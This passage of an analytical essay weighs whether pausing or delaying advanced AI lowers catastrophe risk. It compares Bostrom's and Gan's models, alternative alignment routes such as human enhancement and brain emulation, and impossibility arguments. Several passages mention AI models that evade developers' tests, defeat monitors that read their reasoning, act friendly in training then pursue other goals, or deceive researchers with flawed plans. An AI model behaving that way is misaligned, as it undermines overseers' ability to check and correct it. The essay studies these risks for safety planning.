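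| Years until AGI is possible | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The figures 1.3 and 6.3 recur because progress slows at those dates, and waiting is often worthwhile only until one of them. The pauses are short partly because Bostrom judges them by the interests of people now alive and partly because he discounts future years.

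When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how soon AGI arrives, speeding up is best in many of the scenarios. If the risk today is 50% and AGI is five years away, the best plan is to develop it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launch. If the risk is 95%, the best plan is to let the five years pass and then pause for five more. The advice to hurry depends on the existing-people standard. Under the impersonal standard, even 5% safety progress a year is worth far more than avoiding a background hazard of 0.1%, so there would be no reason to skip those five years of research.

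The AI Futures Project also thinks that late months are the most valuable, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. It therefore sees a drawback in rules that fix a constant share of compute for capability research, since most of the time they add comes while AI is still relatively weak.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion in the main scenario, where the best time for a 12-month pause is the very start of takeoff. During the pause, the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety research. An early pause is best because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows, and because the first model is not very dangerous to keep running. Gan also tests versions in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, because researchers have stronger models to work with, and versions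 in which half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end.

| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
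| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A long wait before pausing is best only when research becomes more productive over time and early knowledge fades. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only about three points more than pausing at once. Waiting does more harm than that if productivity is constant and knowledge lasts. In that case, by Gan's formula, a pause that starts in month 9.2 lowers the risk by about 51 points, nine fewer than an immediate pause. On these numbers, someone unsure which assumptions hold would have reason to start early.

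This does not refute Bostrom, because the two models make different assumptions about how safety research speeds up. Gan tests a threefold rise in research productivity, spread over all of takeoff. In the scenarios tabulated above, Bostrom has risk falling by 5% a year until AGI is possible and by 70% a year from then on, about a 23-fold rise in the continuous rate. With a jump that large, waiting for the real system could well be better, even if early knowledge lasted.

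Gan and Bostrom also mean different things by an early pause. Gan's month 0 is when AI has fully automated software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for this between 2027 and 2030, so Gan's result doesn't support pausing before then. Bostrom's pause begins when AGI is ready to deploy, which is probably late in Gan's takeoff.

The most important difference between Bostrom's multiphase model and Gan's scenario is how much danger a finished system poses while it is kept in the laboratory. In Bostrom's model, AI adds no danger during the pause unless he separately raises the background death rate. In Gan's scenario, keeping the final model running at the end of a full-speed takeoff has a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month. A late pause gives developers the best conditions for research if they can contain their strongest system,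 but it comes when waiting is most dangerous if they can't. Switching the system off would reduce the danger, but researchers could then no longer study and use it, which was much of the reason to expect a burst of progress.

A late pause also requires good timing. In Gan's most favourable case for waiting, productivity rises and knowledge fades. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, about three times looser than in the main scenario, a 12-month pause stays within it only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge, and a later one starts after the company has already broken the ceiling.

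A government might easily miss a ten-week window. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to pause later may change its mind, or that people may not agree that AI has reached a milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. Pausing early would also give officials practice. Bostrom worries instead that people will think an early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Both worries are plausible, but Bostrom's applies mainly to a pause long before takeoff, because the reason for stopping should be easier to see once AI has automated software engineering.

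### When extra months produce little safety

Some research has to happen in sequence, because an experiment that depends on an earlier result must wait for it, however much compute is available. Gan accounts for this only roughly, through diminishing returns, so moving all compute into safety research gives it 20 times its usual share but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The real gain could be smaller. If extra compute did not speed up learning at all, each halving of the hazard would take about eight months at the fitted productivity, and the scenario's 5.8 halvings would take 47 months. To keep both promises within 30 months, research would have to be about 1.57 times as productive as the fitted value, instead of 0.57 times. Sequential work therefore supports delay in one respect, since companies can't replace the missing time with more computers, but it also means that a year of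 delay yields only an ordinary year of progress.

A pause might not free any compute for safety research. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's proposals is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety, but thinks regulators would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, because most projects probably mix the two.

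In Gan's scenario, a pause that moves capability compute into safety research lowers the risk by 55 points, while a pause of the same length that sends all of it to customers lowers the risk by 12. In the second case, the company still learns from its deployed models, at half the usual rate. About four of the 12 points come instead from compute growth during the pause, which means the company spends less time at the most dangerous levels once it resumes. This part of the reduction relies on the assumption that advancing faster does not make each step more dangerous.

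The AI Futures Project suggests a way to reserve compute for safety without classifying every project. Companies would have to devote up to about 25% of their compute to research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could use. But companies would not want to reveal their best production methods, so the published research might be less relevant to the systems that matter most.

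When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, the pause with safety research still lowers the risk by 49 points. Getting compute to safety researchers matters much more than ensuring that none of their discoveries advance capability.

Even if the compute goes to safety, nobody knows how much the research will achieve. On Bostrom's schedule, tabulated above, the risk falls by about half in the first two and a half years after AGI becomes possible. To meet Gan's ceiling, research would have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57 in the same time. These numbers are illustrative, and the models define risk differently, but someone who believed Bostrom's rates would have little hope of meeting Gan's ceiling.

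A government that does not know how quickly research reduces risk can fix either the length of the delay or the remaining risk, but not both. If it enforces Gan's ceiling on risk, the required delay is 12 months at the fitted research productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If it instead orders a one-year pause with safety research, the remaining risk varies. Starting from 75%, the pause lowers the risk by about 55 percentage points at the fitted productivity, 35 at half of it and 21 at a quarter.

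Waiting a year is therefore still worthwhile even if the estimated rate is far off. Between 0.75% and 2.5% of people now alive would die of other causes during that year, depending on which mortality figure from the previous section is used. A 21-point reduction in risk outweighs those deaths under either the existing-people or the impersonal standard. But the launch would still carry a 54% risk, so a year would not be enough to make AI safe if the estimate were that far off.

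Some kinds of delay increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and gives 25% to safety. With safety research at its fitted productivity, the rule lowers the risk by 59 points. If safety research produces no knowledge, the same rule raises the risk by about five points, because the company passes through the same dangerous levels more slowly without being better protected.

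Research that works on current models can also fail on stronger ones. For example, a monitoring method that relies on reading a model's written reasoning is of little use for a later model that reasons in a form people can't read. If half of early knowledge stops applying by the end of takeoff, the research productivity required for Gan's policy of learning first rises from 0.69 to 1.07 times the fitted value, so the policy fails even if research is as productive as the scenario supposes.

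Gan assumes that this loss is gradual, which gives researchers a chance to replace methods that no longer work. The loss could also be sudden, for instance if models became able to recognise and evade the tests that developers rely on. The methods behind years of measured progress would then fail just when they were needed, and spending more time on them would barely reduce the risk at launch.

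## If alignment can be solved only by another route

Some people expect present methods to fail before AI reaches superintelligence, no matter how long developers refine them. In case B of the running example, the risk therefore stays at 95% until someone completes an alternative route in year 25, and then falls to 10%.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a version of this belief in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. Their claim is narrower than the title. *Book Review* restates it as the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions with "anything close to current techniques". They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers aren't clever enough to solve it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the supplement, they propose shutting down frontier AI development and using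 part of the time gained to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment.

### The argument for smarter humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers judge their own ideas poorly, much like the alchemists who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. A researcher's belief that they have a solution is therefore weak evidence that they have one. In most sciences this misplaced confidence does little harm, because researchers can correct a theory after an experiment fails. But a failed experiment with superintelligence could kill everyone, so the theory has to be right the first time.

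One objection is that researchers can experiment on weaker systems first. Case B is correct only if those experiments teach them very little about superintelligence. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to the evolution of human appetites. The drives that led our ancestors to eat healthy meals on the savannah don't reliably lead us to do so now that we can make Oreos. An AI that acts friendly in training may likewise pursue something else once it has more options. The analogy shows how good behaviour could break down, but a reader could accept it and still put the risk well below 95%.

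Next, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI cannot solve alignment for us. An AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would be clever enough to deceive them, and they couldn't tell a correct solution from a flawed one or a trap. Finding flaws would not help much if developers kept asking for new plans until they got one too complicated to fault.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful, giving the idea "a real shot" while granting that it could plausibly fail. It proposes first automating the research that experiments can check, then using the results to automate conceptual research, which is harder to check. This disagreement matters more to the argument than any other, because if AI can safely do alignment research, present methods do lower the risk, and case A describes the world better than case B.

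The third premise is that smarter humans would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and learn to expect success only when they were going to succeed. Nobody has met such a person, so the evidence is indirect. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little data, but one great insight in physics doesn't show that his judgement was reliable. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, which strongly favours enhancement, grants that wisdom and sanity are probably even harder to increase than intelligence. Its author hopes that if enough people are very intelligent, some will also happen to be wise and sane.

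Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as the rest of us. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Millidge (2025) replies that humans are known to be badly aligned. They have selfish drives, some of them scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Developers can copy an AI, monitor much of its reasoning and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, but nobody can do these things with a person. Researchers also barely understand how genes affect character, and any experiment on that question would take about 20 years.

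Much of this applies to a more ambitious programme than the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Millidge imagines spending as much as companies now spend on AI data centres, which might produce ten million enhanced people a year, some with IQs above 300. Society would soon depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a modestly enhanced group of researchers who are visibly altruistic and work in a well-designed institution. They accept that such a group might try to seize power, but consider this easier to prevent than a takeover by an AI with alien motives. That seems right for a small group, but it is less reassuring if, as the *FAQ* suggests, the plan needs enough enhanced people that some will happen to be wise.

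### How long enhancement would take

Companies already sell a weak form of genetic enhancement. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of an embryo's height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Herasight, one of the companies covered in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026), also screens embryos for IQ.

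The IQ gains from embryo selection are small. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Cell*, which estimated that choosing among ten embryos would add about three IQ points on average. Many couples have only two or three viable embryos. Having far more would not help much by itself. If the predictions follow a bell curve and are no more accurate than in that study, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain about six points, and the best of a million nine or ten.

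To produce researchers more capable than von Neumann, scientists would have to edit many genes at once or select embryos over many rounds, using cells from the best embryos to make the eggs and sperm for the next round. The main plans therefore rely on growing eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have done this in mice, but Landecker and Clark (2026) write in *Considerations for the future of in vitro gametogenesis in fertility care* that the technique is not yet feasible for human reproduction.

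Millidge expects the necessary technologies to take 15 to 30 years. The first enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and more time to solve alignment, so the whole route would take 40 to 50 years. Supporters are only a little more optimistic. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* surveys techniques that its author considers plausibly feasible within two decades, and the *FAQ* adds 15 or 20 years for the children to grow up. By either estimate, the route takes longer than the 25 years in case B.

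Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a new generation, but the *FAQ* argues that it would probably still take decades, because nobody knows how to make an adult much more intelligent and each experiment would last months or years. Enhancing a new generation could instead draw on data from billions of living people about which genes go with intelligence. The author would change course if there were a project to enhance adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but nothing like that exists. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to give $2–4 million to human enhancement and empowerment, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026).

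*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) discusses the worry that enhancement could also increase the danger, because a world with more brilliant people would have more people capable of building misaligned AI. On the other hand, the *FAQ* suggests that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if smarter humans could provide many of the same benefits, though this effect would probably not be large. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether an effective ban on dangerous AI is already in force when the enhanced generation grows up.

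### Emulating a human brain

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) defines whole brain emulation as scanning a brain, decoding its circuitry and running a simulation that reproduces each of the original's functions. An emulated person would have human values from the start. With enough computing power, the emulation could think faster than a biological human, copy itself, and perhaps carefully improve its own mind.

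*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) explains that a brain emulation requires recordings of neural activity, a map of the connections between neurons, and a mathematical model that combines the two. In 2024, a group at Berkeley modelled all 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly well enough to reproduce feeding and grooming, but the simulated fly could not learn or fly, and the researchers had to silence most of its brain. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any adult animal, and the most complete recording covers half the neurons of a tiny worm for a few minutes.

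Schons thinks that if emulations of small brains succeed, the first human brain emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects it to be a generic brain pieced together from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person. That weakens the argument that an emulation would be trustworthy because we know the person it came from.

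*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) adds that the emulation Schons describes would probably be unable to learn. Neurons change their connections over hours and days, and scientists don't know the rules well enough to simulate this. An emulation that couldn't learn might behave like a person for a few minutes, but it could hardly carry out years of alignment research. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might gradually change in personality, as a person can after long-term drug use.

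*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that work on emulation may also lead first to AI that borrows from the brain without copying a whole person. Such an AI would have some of the brain's abilities but might not share the brain's values. Even if emulation came first, someone might later build superintelligent AI, and humanity would then face a second dangerous transition. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but he is unsure whether it reduces the total risk.

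*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, arguing that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad because AI companies could use the partial results long before anyone had a complete emulation. However, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. These views are compatible. A small programme would probably reveal little that AI companies could use, but it wouldn't produce an emulation either. A programme large enough to succeed would have to pass through the 5% to 95% range, where AI companies could use its results.

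### Building AI in a different way

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes replacing tests of an AI's behaviour with mathematical guarantees. Developers would write a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the AI meets the specification in that model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Such a proof can cover every situation the model describes, not just those that someone thought to test.

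But the proof holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. Engineers need a good model of a power grid to prove that an AI will keep the grid within safe limits, and to prove that a superintelligence will not harm people, they would need a model of people, their institutions and whatever the superintelligence might invent. Building that model might be as hard as solving alignment, so the approach looks much more promising for narrow systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed it with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

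*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, with honest estimates of uncertainty. The system could help with research, including on safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in funding.

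A Scientist AI might not stay harmless for long. Anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Companies have a strong reason to do this because agents can do more paid work. A Scientist AI therefore lowers the risk at launch only if something also stops people from converting it or building ordinary agents instead.

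These two routes don't require waiting for children to grow up, so they could be much faster than enhancement. How long they would take is harder to predict, because it depends on unsolved research problems. Since both involve building powerful AI, a pause on all advanced AI research would stop them too. Regulators would have to let some of this work continue without letting companies use it as an excuse to build the systems the pause was meant to prevent.

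### Why the value of a delay jumps

If a launch at any given date would give each survivor V more years of life on average, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

E(t) = 40 + (V − 40) × e^(−t/40)

This is the rearranged formula from the second section. In case B, V is 70 before year 25, when people have a 5% chance of another 1,400 years, and 1,260 from year 25, when the chance is 90%. The last column of the table uses the impersonal standard, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

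| Launch after | Risk at launch | Expected life-years per person now alive | Chance that civilisation survives and launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 95% | 70 | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 95% | 63 | 5.0% |
| 24 years | 95% | 56 | 4.9% |
| 25 years | 10% | 693 | 87.8% |
| 30 years | 10% | 616 | 87.3% |
| 40 years | 10% | 489 | 86.5% |

In case B, a ten-year pause costs people now alive about seven expected life-years each, while a 25-year pause gives them about ten times as many as launching now. (If the initial risk were above about 97%, even the ten-year pause would help, because the ordinary years of life would be worth more than the gamble.)

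Ending the pause slightly too early is much worse than ending it slightly too late. Ending it a year before the route is complete loses more than 600 expected life-years per person, while waiting a year longer than necessary loses about 16.

The route can be worth waiting for even if it takes much longer than 25 years. If it takes 45 years, in the middle of Millidge's range, people now alive can expect about 436 life-years, more than six times what they get from launching at once. But as with slow progress on present methods, a long delay makes sense for people now alive only if the risk of launching today is high. If that risk were 50% instead of 95%, launching at once would give them 700 life-years, slightly more than waiting 25 years for the route.

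### A longer pause or a faster route

The *FAQ* compares a pause without work on the other route to bailing out a boat without repairing the hull. It argues that if a society has only one long-term way to safety, having it ready a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone launches dangerous AI, a figure the *FAQ* uses for illustration, and the route takes 40 years. The chance of completing the route in time is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A ten-year pause that no one violates leaves 30 dangerous years, which raises the chance to 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Funding that shortens the route by ten years has the same effect. Doing both raises the chance to 36%.

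For people alive today, however, a faster route is better than a longer pause. Suppose a pause ends after 20 years, five years before the route in case B is complete. Extending the pause by five years gives 693 expected life-years per person, but finishing the route five years sooner gives 780, because fewer people die while waiting. Under the impersonal standard, the two are almost equal, with an 88% chance of success either way.

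Speeding up these routes with more funding would also probably be cheap at first, since some of them receive so little money now. But money cannot shorten every step. Even if strong genetic enhancement were possible tomorrow, the first enhanced children would need about two decades to grow up, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve alignment. Those steps require delaying AI, unless dangerous AI is a long way off anyway.

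Work on the route can also do more harm than good if it speeds up dangerous AI. In the example above, if research on brain emulation raised the yearly chance of a dangerous launch from 5% to 6%, it would have to bring the route forward by about seven years to break even. This risk counts heavily against emulation and somewhat against a Scientist AI. Genetic enhancement avoids it at least until the children grow up.

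### When nobody knows how long the route is

Forecasts of how long these routes will take have changed a lot, some getting longer and others shorter. A commenter on *We have to upgrade* once hoped for substantial human enhancement in 15 to 30 years, but later raised the estimate to 50 to 75 years, partly because medical research focuses on curing disease rather than improving healthy people. Estimates for brain mapping have fallen. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain's connections could take 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough.

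This uncertainty makes a fixed pause a poor choice in case B. If a government chose 25 years and the route took 27, people would get about 56 expected life-years instead of 661. A pause with a release condition avoids this mistake, provided someone can tell when the route is complete. The first enhanced child or working emulation would not be enough to end the pause, because the risk falls only once someone has used the route to make a launch safe.

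AI might shorten the route. Yudkowsky and Soares think narrow AI for biotechnology could speed up enhancement, so a pause that exempted such tools would lose little. More general AI might help more, but would also be more dangerous. In case B, shortening the route from 25 years to 15 would raise expected life-years from 693 to 879. People alive today would benefit from using AI to do this even if it carried a 21% chance of killing everyone at the outset. Under the impersonal standard, the acceptable chance is about 1%.

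Schons doubts that AI would speed up emulation as much as people expect, because much of the work involves handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would take about a year even with help from superintelligence. That help comes too late for a society that needs the emulation to make superintelligence safe, because the dangerous launch has already happened.

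The most practical objection is that no government could keep a pause going for decades. A pause that long would need an international treaty and, as computing became cheaper, probably restrictions on research. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that enhanced humans could not win a race against AI companies, so the shutdown has to come first. They also want people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway. That makes a shutdown politically easier but does not ensure that anyone will work on another route to alignment once it begins.

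If the present risk is high enough, a pause can be worth attempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a government starts a 25-year pause, after which AI is launched whether or not the route is complete. If the risk today is 95%, people now alive do better with the pause than with an immediate launch as long as the route has more than about a 2% chance of being ready. The chance must be above 21% if the risk is 80%, and above 65% if the risk is 60%. Under the impersonal standard, a 2% chance is enough even when the present risk is 60%.

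## If alignment cannot be solved

In case C of the running example, the risk at launch stays the same however long people wait. Several writers argue that alignment is impossible, but their arguments support two different conclusions, either that nobody can prove an advanced AI is safe or that no advanced AI can be safe. Only the second would keep the risk high forever, because people can make many things safer without being able to prove them safe.

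### Whether people can control a superior intelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, criticizes researchers for trying to control superintelligence without first showing that it can be controlled. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by pulling over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants to stop for a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

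Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to disobey can't follow the order, because obeying would mean disobeying. Under delegated control, the AI is in charge and may impose values that people today would reject. He thinks the two kinds of control in between trade control against safety without guaranteeing either.

The paradox shows only that nothing can carry out every possible order, including contradictory ones. An employee can't obey an order to disobey either, and that doesn't make employees dangerous. Yampolskiy later accepted much of this criticism. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than 40 results and say which have been proved. They describe the uncontrollability proof as valid only "under degenerate conditions" and point out that it applies equally to humans, even to a person's control over themselves. The proof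 also covers only explicit control.

The argument about delegated control is more serious, but it doesn't show that launch would be a catastrophe. Yampolskiy writes that losing control to an AI need not mean an existential risk, so whether his argument implies a high risk at launch depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Gan defines catastrophe as irreversible loss of human control, which would include even a world run by a kind and competent AI.

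Other results in the survey show that particular tasks are impossible without extra assumptions. For example, nobody can infer a person's wishes from their behaviour alone, because different wishes combined with different planning mistakes could produce the same behaviour. That makes it harder to teach an AI human values. But people face the same difficulty with each other, and usually manage by assuming that others are roughly like themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results rule out perfect guarantees of safety but leave probabilistic ones attainable.

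Yampolskiy quotes a more general objection from Yudkowsky. The claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory covers every possible mind, including human ones, and some humans are kind and wish they were kinder. This doesn't show that anyone can build a kind superintelligence, but it does make a proof of impossibility seem unlikely.

### Why no program can check every program

The most rigorous results come from computability theory, which studies what programs can calculate. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can check, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares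 the checker to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author can make the catalogue wrong by looking up their own book and doing the opposite.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that later appeared in a journal in 2021, use Turing's result to show that no program can always tell whether another program would harm people:

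1. Suppose a harm checker exists that gives the right answer for every program in a finite time.
2. Take any program T that runs in isolation and so can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a second program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The second program harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs forever.
5. The harm checker's answer about the second program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since no program can work that out for every T, the harm checker cannot exist.

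Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Melo and colleagues use it to show that no program can check every AI for alignment.

These proofs rule out a checker that is right about every program, but they allow one that sometimes returns "don't know". A developer could run only the programs that such a checker had proved harmless. This would reject some safe programs, but it wouldn't let a dangerous one through. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count an AI as containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever it is harmless.

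A problem with no general solution can still have solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. No program can identify them all, and when the paper appeared, about 40 machines with only five working states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved all of them.

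Alfonseca and colleagues recognize that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think this won't help with superintelligence, which must be able to perform any computation and respond to the whole state of the world. Their argument is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it isn't part of their theorem. Engineers have proved, for instance, that the operating-system kernel seL4 keeps programs out of each other's memory, whatever those programs compute. Proving that an AI won't harm people is far harder, partly because harm is much harder to define than access to memory.

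Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people rely on unproven software every day. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people open apps without worrying. They doubt that superintelligence would deserve the same confidence, since a system that keeps learning is harder to predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can still have a predictable result, just as a beginner who can't foresee a chess program's moves can be fairly sure of losing to it.

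*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) similarly concludes that using more computing power can raise the probability that a proof or program is free of errors, but never to 100%. On the risk curves, this means R(t) can fall but will not reach zero. That hardly changes the value of delay. If research could never remove 5 percentage points of the 50% risk in case A, the best wait for people alive today would be about 8.9 years instead of 9.4.

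### Building AI from parts known to be safe

If no general method can check every AI, developers could build only AIs that they know how to check. Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, without a general method for checking them.

They particularly emphasize systems that always stop. A basic neural network always stops because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Someone could in principle check its answer to every possible input, but there are more possible 40-character messages than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply, so that everything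 the system outputs satisfies the judge.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, the program that recognises unacceptable outputs. Writing that program is a large part of the alignment problem, and Melo and colleagues call it the main practical difficulty. For an AI that gives advice or designs machines, the judge might need to assess the consequences nearly as well as the AI does.

Agents add a further difficulty because they run a model repeatedly, acting on each result before running it again. An agent may therefore never stop, even though each run does. The judge may also approve each action separately and miss the harm they do together, for example when an agent buys the ingredients of a poison one at a time. Melo and colleagues would force agents to stop, using either a counter or a penalty that grows until no reward can outweigh it. That addresses endless running, but an agent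 can still do a great deal of damage before it stops.

Even for a system that always stops, the check may take too long. Melo and colleagues therefore want designs with few possible end states, perhaps about 32, so that specialists can examine each one. They also stress that a system whose alignment can be checked is not necessarily aligned. Their argument shows that computability theory does not rule out provably safe AI, but not that anyone can make such an AI powerful enough to be useful. Someone who finds the argument promising should probably believe in case B rather than case C, with provably safe design as the alternative route.

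### Whether AI would drift away from what humans need

A different argument implies that advanced AI would eventually kill everyone even if its designers had aligned it at first. Forrest Landry originated the argument, and Remmelt Ellen has presented it to AI safety researchers. *Substrate Needs Convergence* considers AI that forms a machine ecosystem able to maintain itself without people. It argues that evolutionary pressure would gradually change such a system towards expanding itself, and that in the long run the system would make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life.

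*The convergent dynamic we missed* sets out three steps:

1. No control system can correct most of the effects that the AI's many interacting parts have on their environment.
2. Some of those effects help the parts that caused them to survive or multiply, so such parts become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from humans, so these effects push the environment outside the range that humans can survive.

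The AI doesn't have to want any of this. A more familiar worry is that an AI would seek resources and power because they are useful for almost any goal. *The convergent dynamic we missed* presents selection as a separate process, which favours parts that happen to persist whatever the system is trying to do, so aligning the AI's goals would not be enough. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* adds that two kinds of agent can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning they depend on similar things to keep going.

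In an exchange about *The Control Problem*, a critic objected that this outcome is plausible but not logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen replied that the critic was imagining robots deciding where to build, but selection doesn't require anyone to decide. This is fair, but it doesn't make the outcome necessary. Selection also favours cells that multiply at the body's expense, yet the body's defences keep most people free of cancer for decades.

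The first step is the weakest. To keep people alive, a control system only has to correct the effects that would make the Earth unlivable, not most of the machines' effects. An aligned superintelligence would try to find and correct those effects, and it could limit how freely its parts copied themselves. It might eventually fail, as bodies do, but proving that it must would require showing that dangerous changes arise faster than the system can correct them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, though its author became less sceptical while studying it.

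This is the only argument so far that, if correct, would show that safe advanced AI is impossible, rather than just that its safety can't be proven, but it is also the least rigorous. The case for believing that the risk can never fall is therefore fairly weak. The belief could still be true, though, and people who hold it need to know what it implies.

### Launching now or never

If the risk stays at 50% however long we wait, delaying advanced AI doesn't make it safer, and fewer of the people alive today will survive to benefit if it goes well. The table gives the expected life-years per person now alive in two versions of case C.

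| Launch after | Risk fixed at 50% | Catastrophe certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 700 | 0 |
| 10 years | 554 | 9 |
| 25 years | 393 | 19 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

At a 50% risk, a ten-year delay loses 146 life-years per person. The constant death rate in the running example exaggerates this loss. If 0.75% of people died each year, as they do today, the loss would be about 41 life-years, but waiting would still gain nothing.

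The choice is therefore between launching now and never launching, which Bostrom considers before he adds timing to his model. Without superintelligence, people can expect 40 more years of life on average. With it, they can expect 1,400 if the launch succeeds and none if it fails. If the risk is x, launching is better for people now alive when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. Never launching is better only above that level.

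Launching after a delay can't be better than both launching now and never launching. Under the formula used for case B, its value is a weighted average of V (the value of launching now) and 40 (the value of never launching). A longer delay gives more weight to the 40, so each year of delay lowers the value if V is above 40 and raises it if V is below 40.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient might sensibly postpone the operation if a better surgeon were on the way. In case C, no better surgeon is coming, so the patient should have the operation immediately or not at all.

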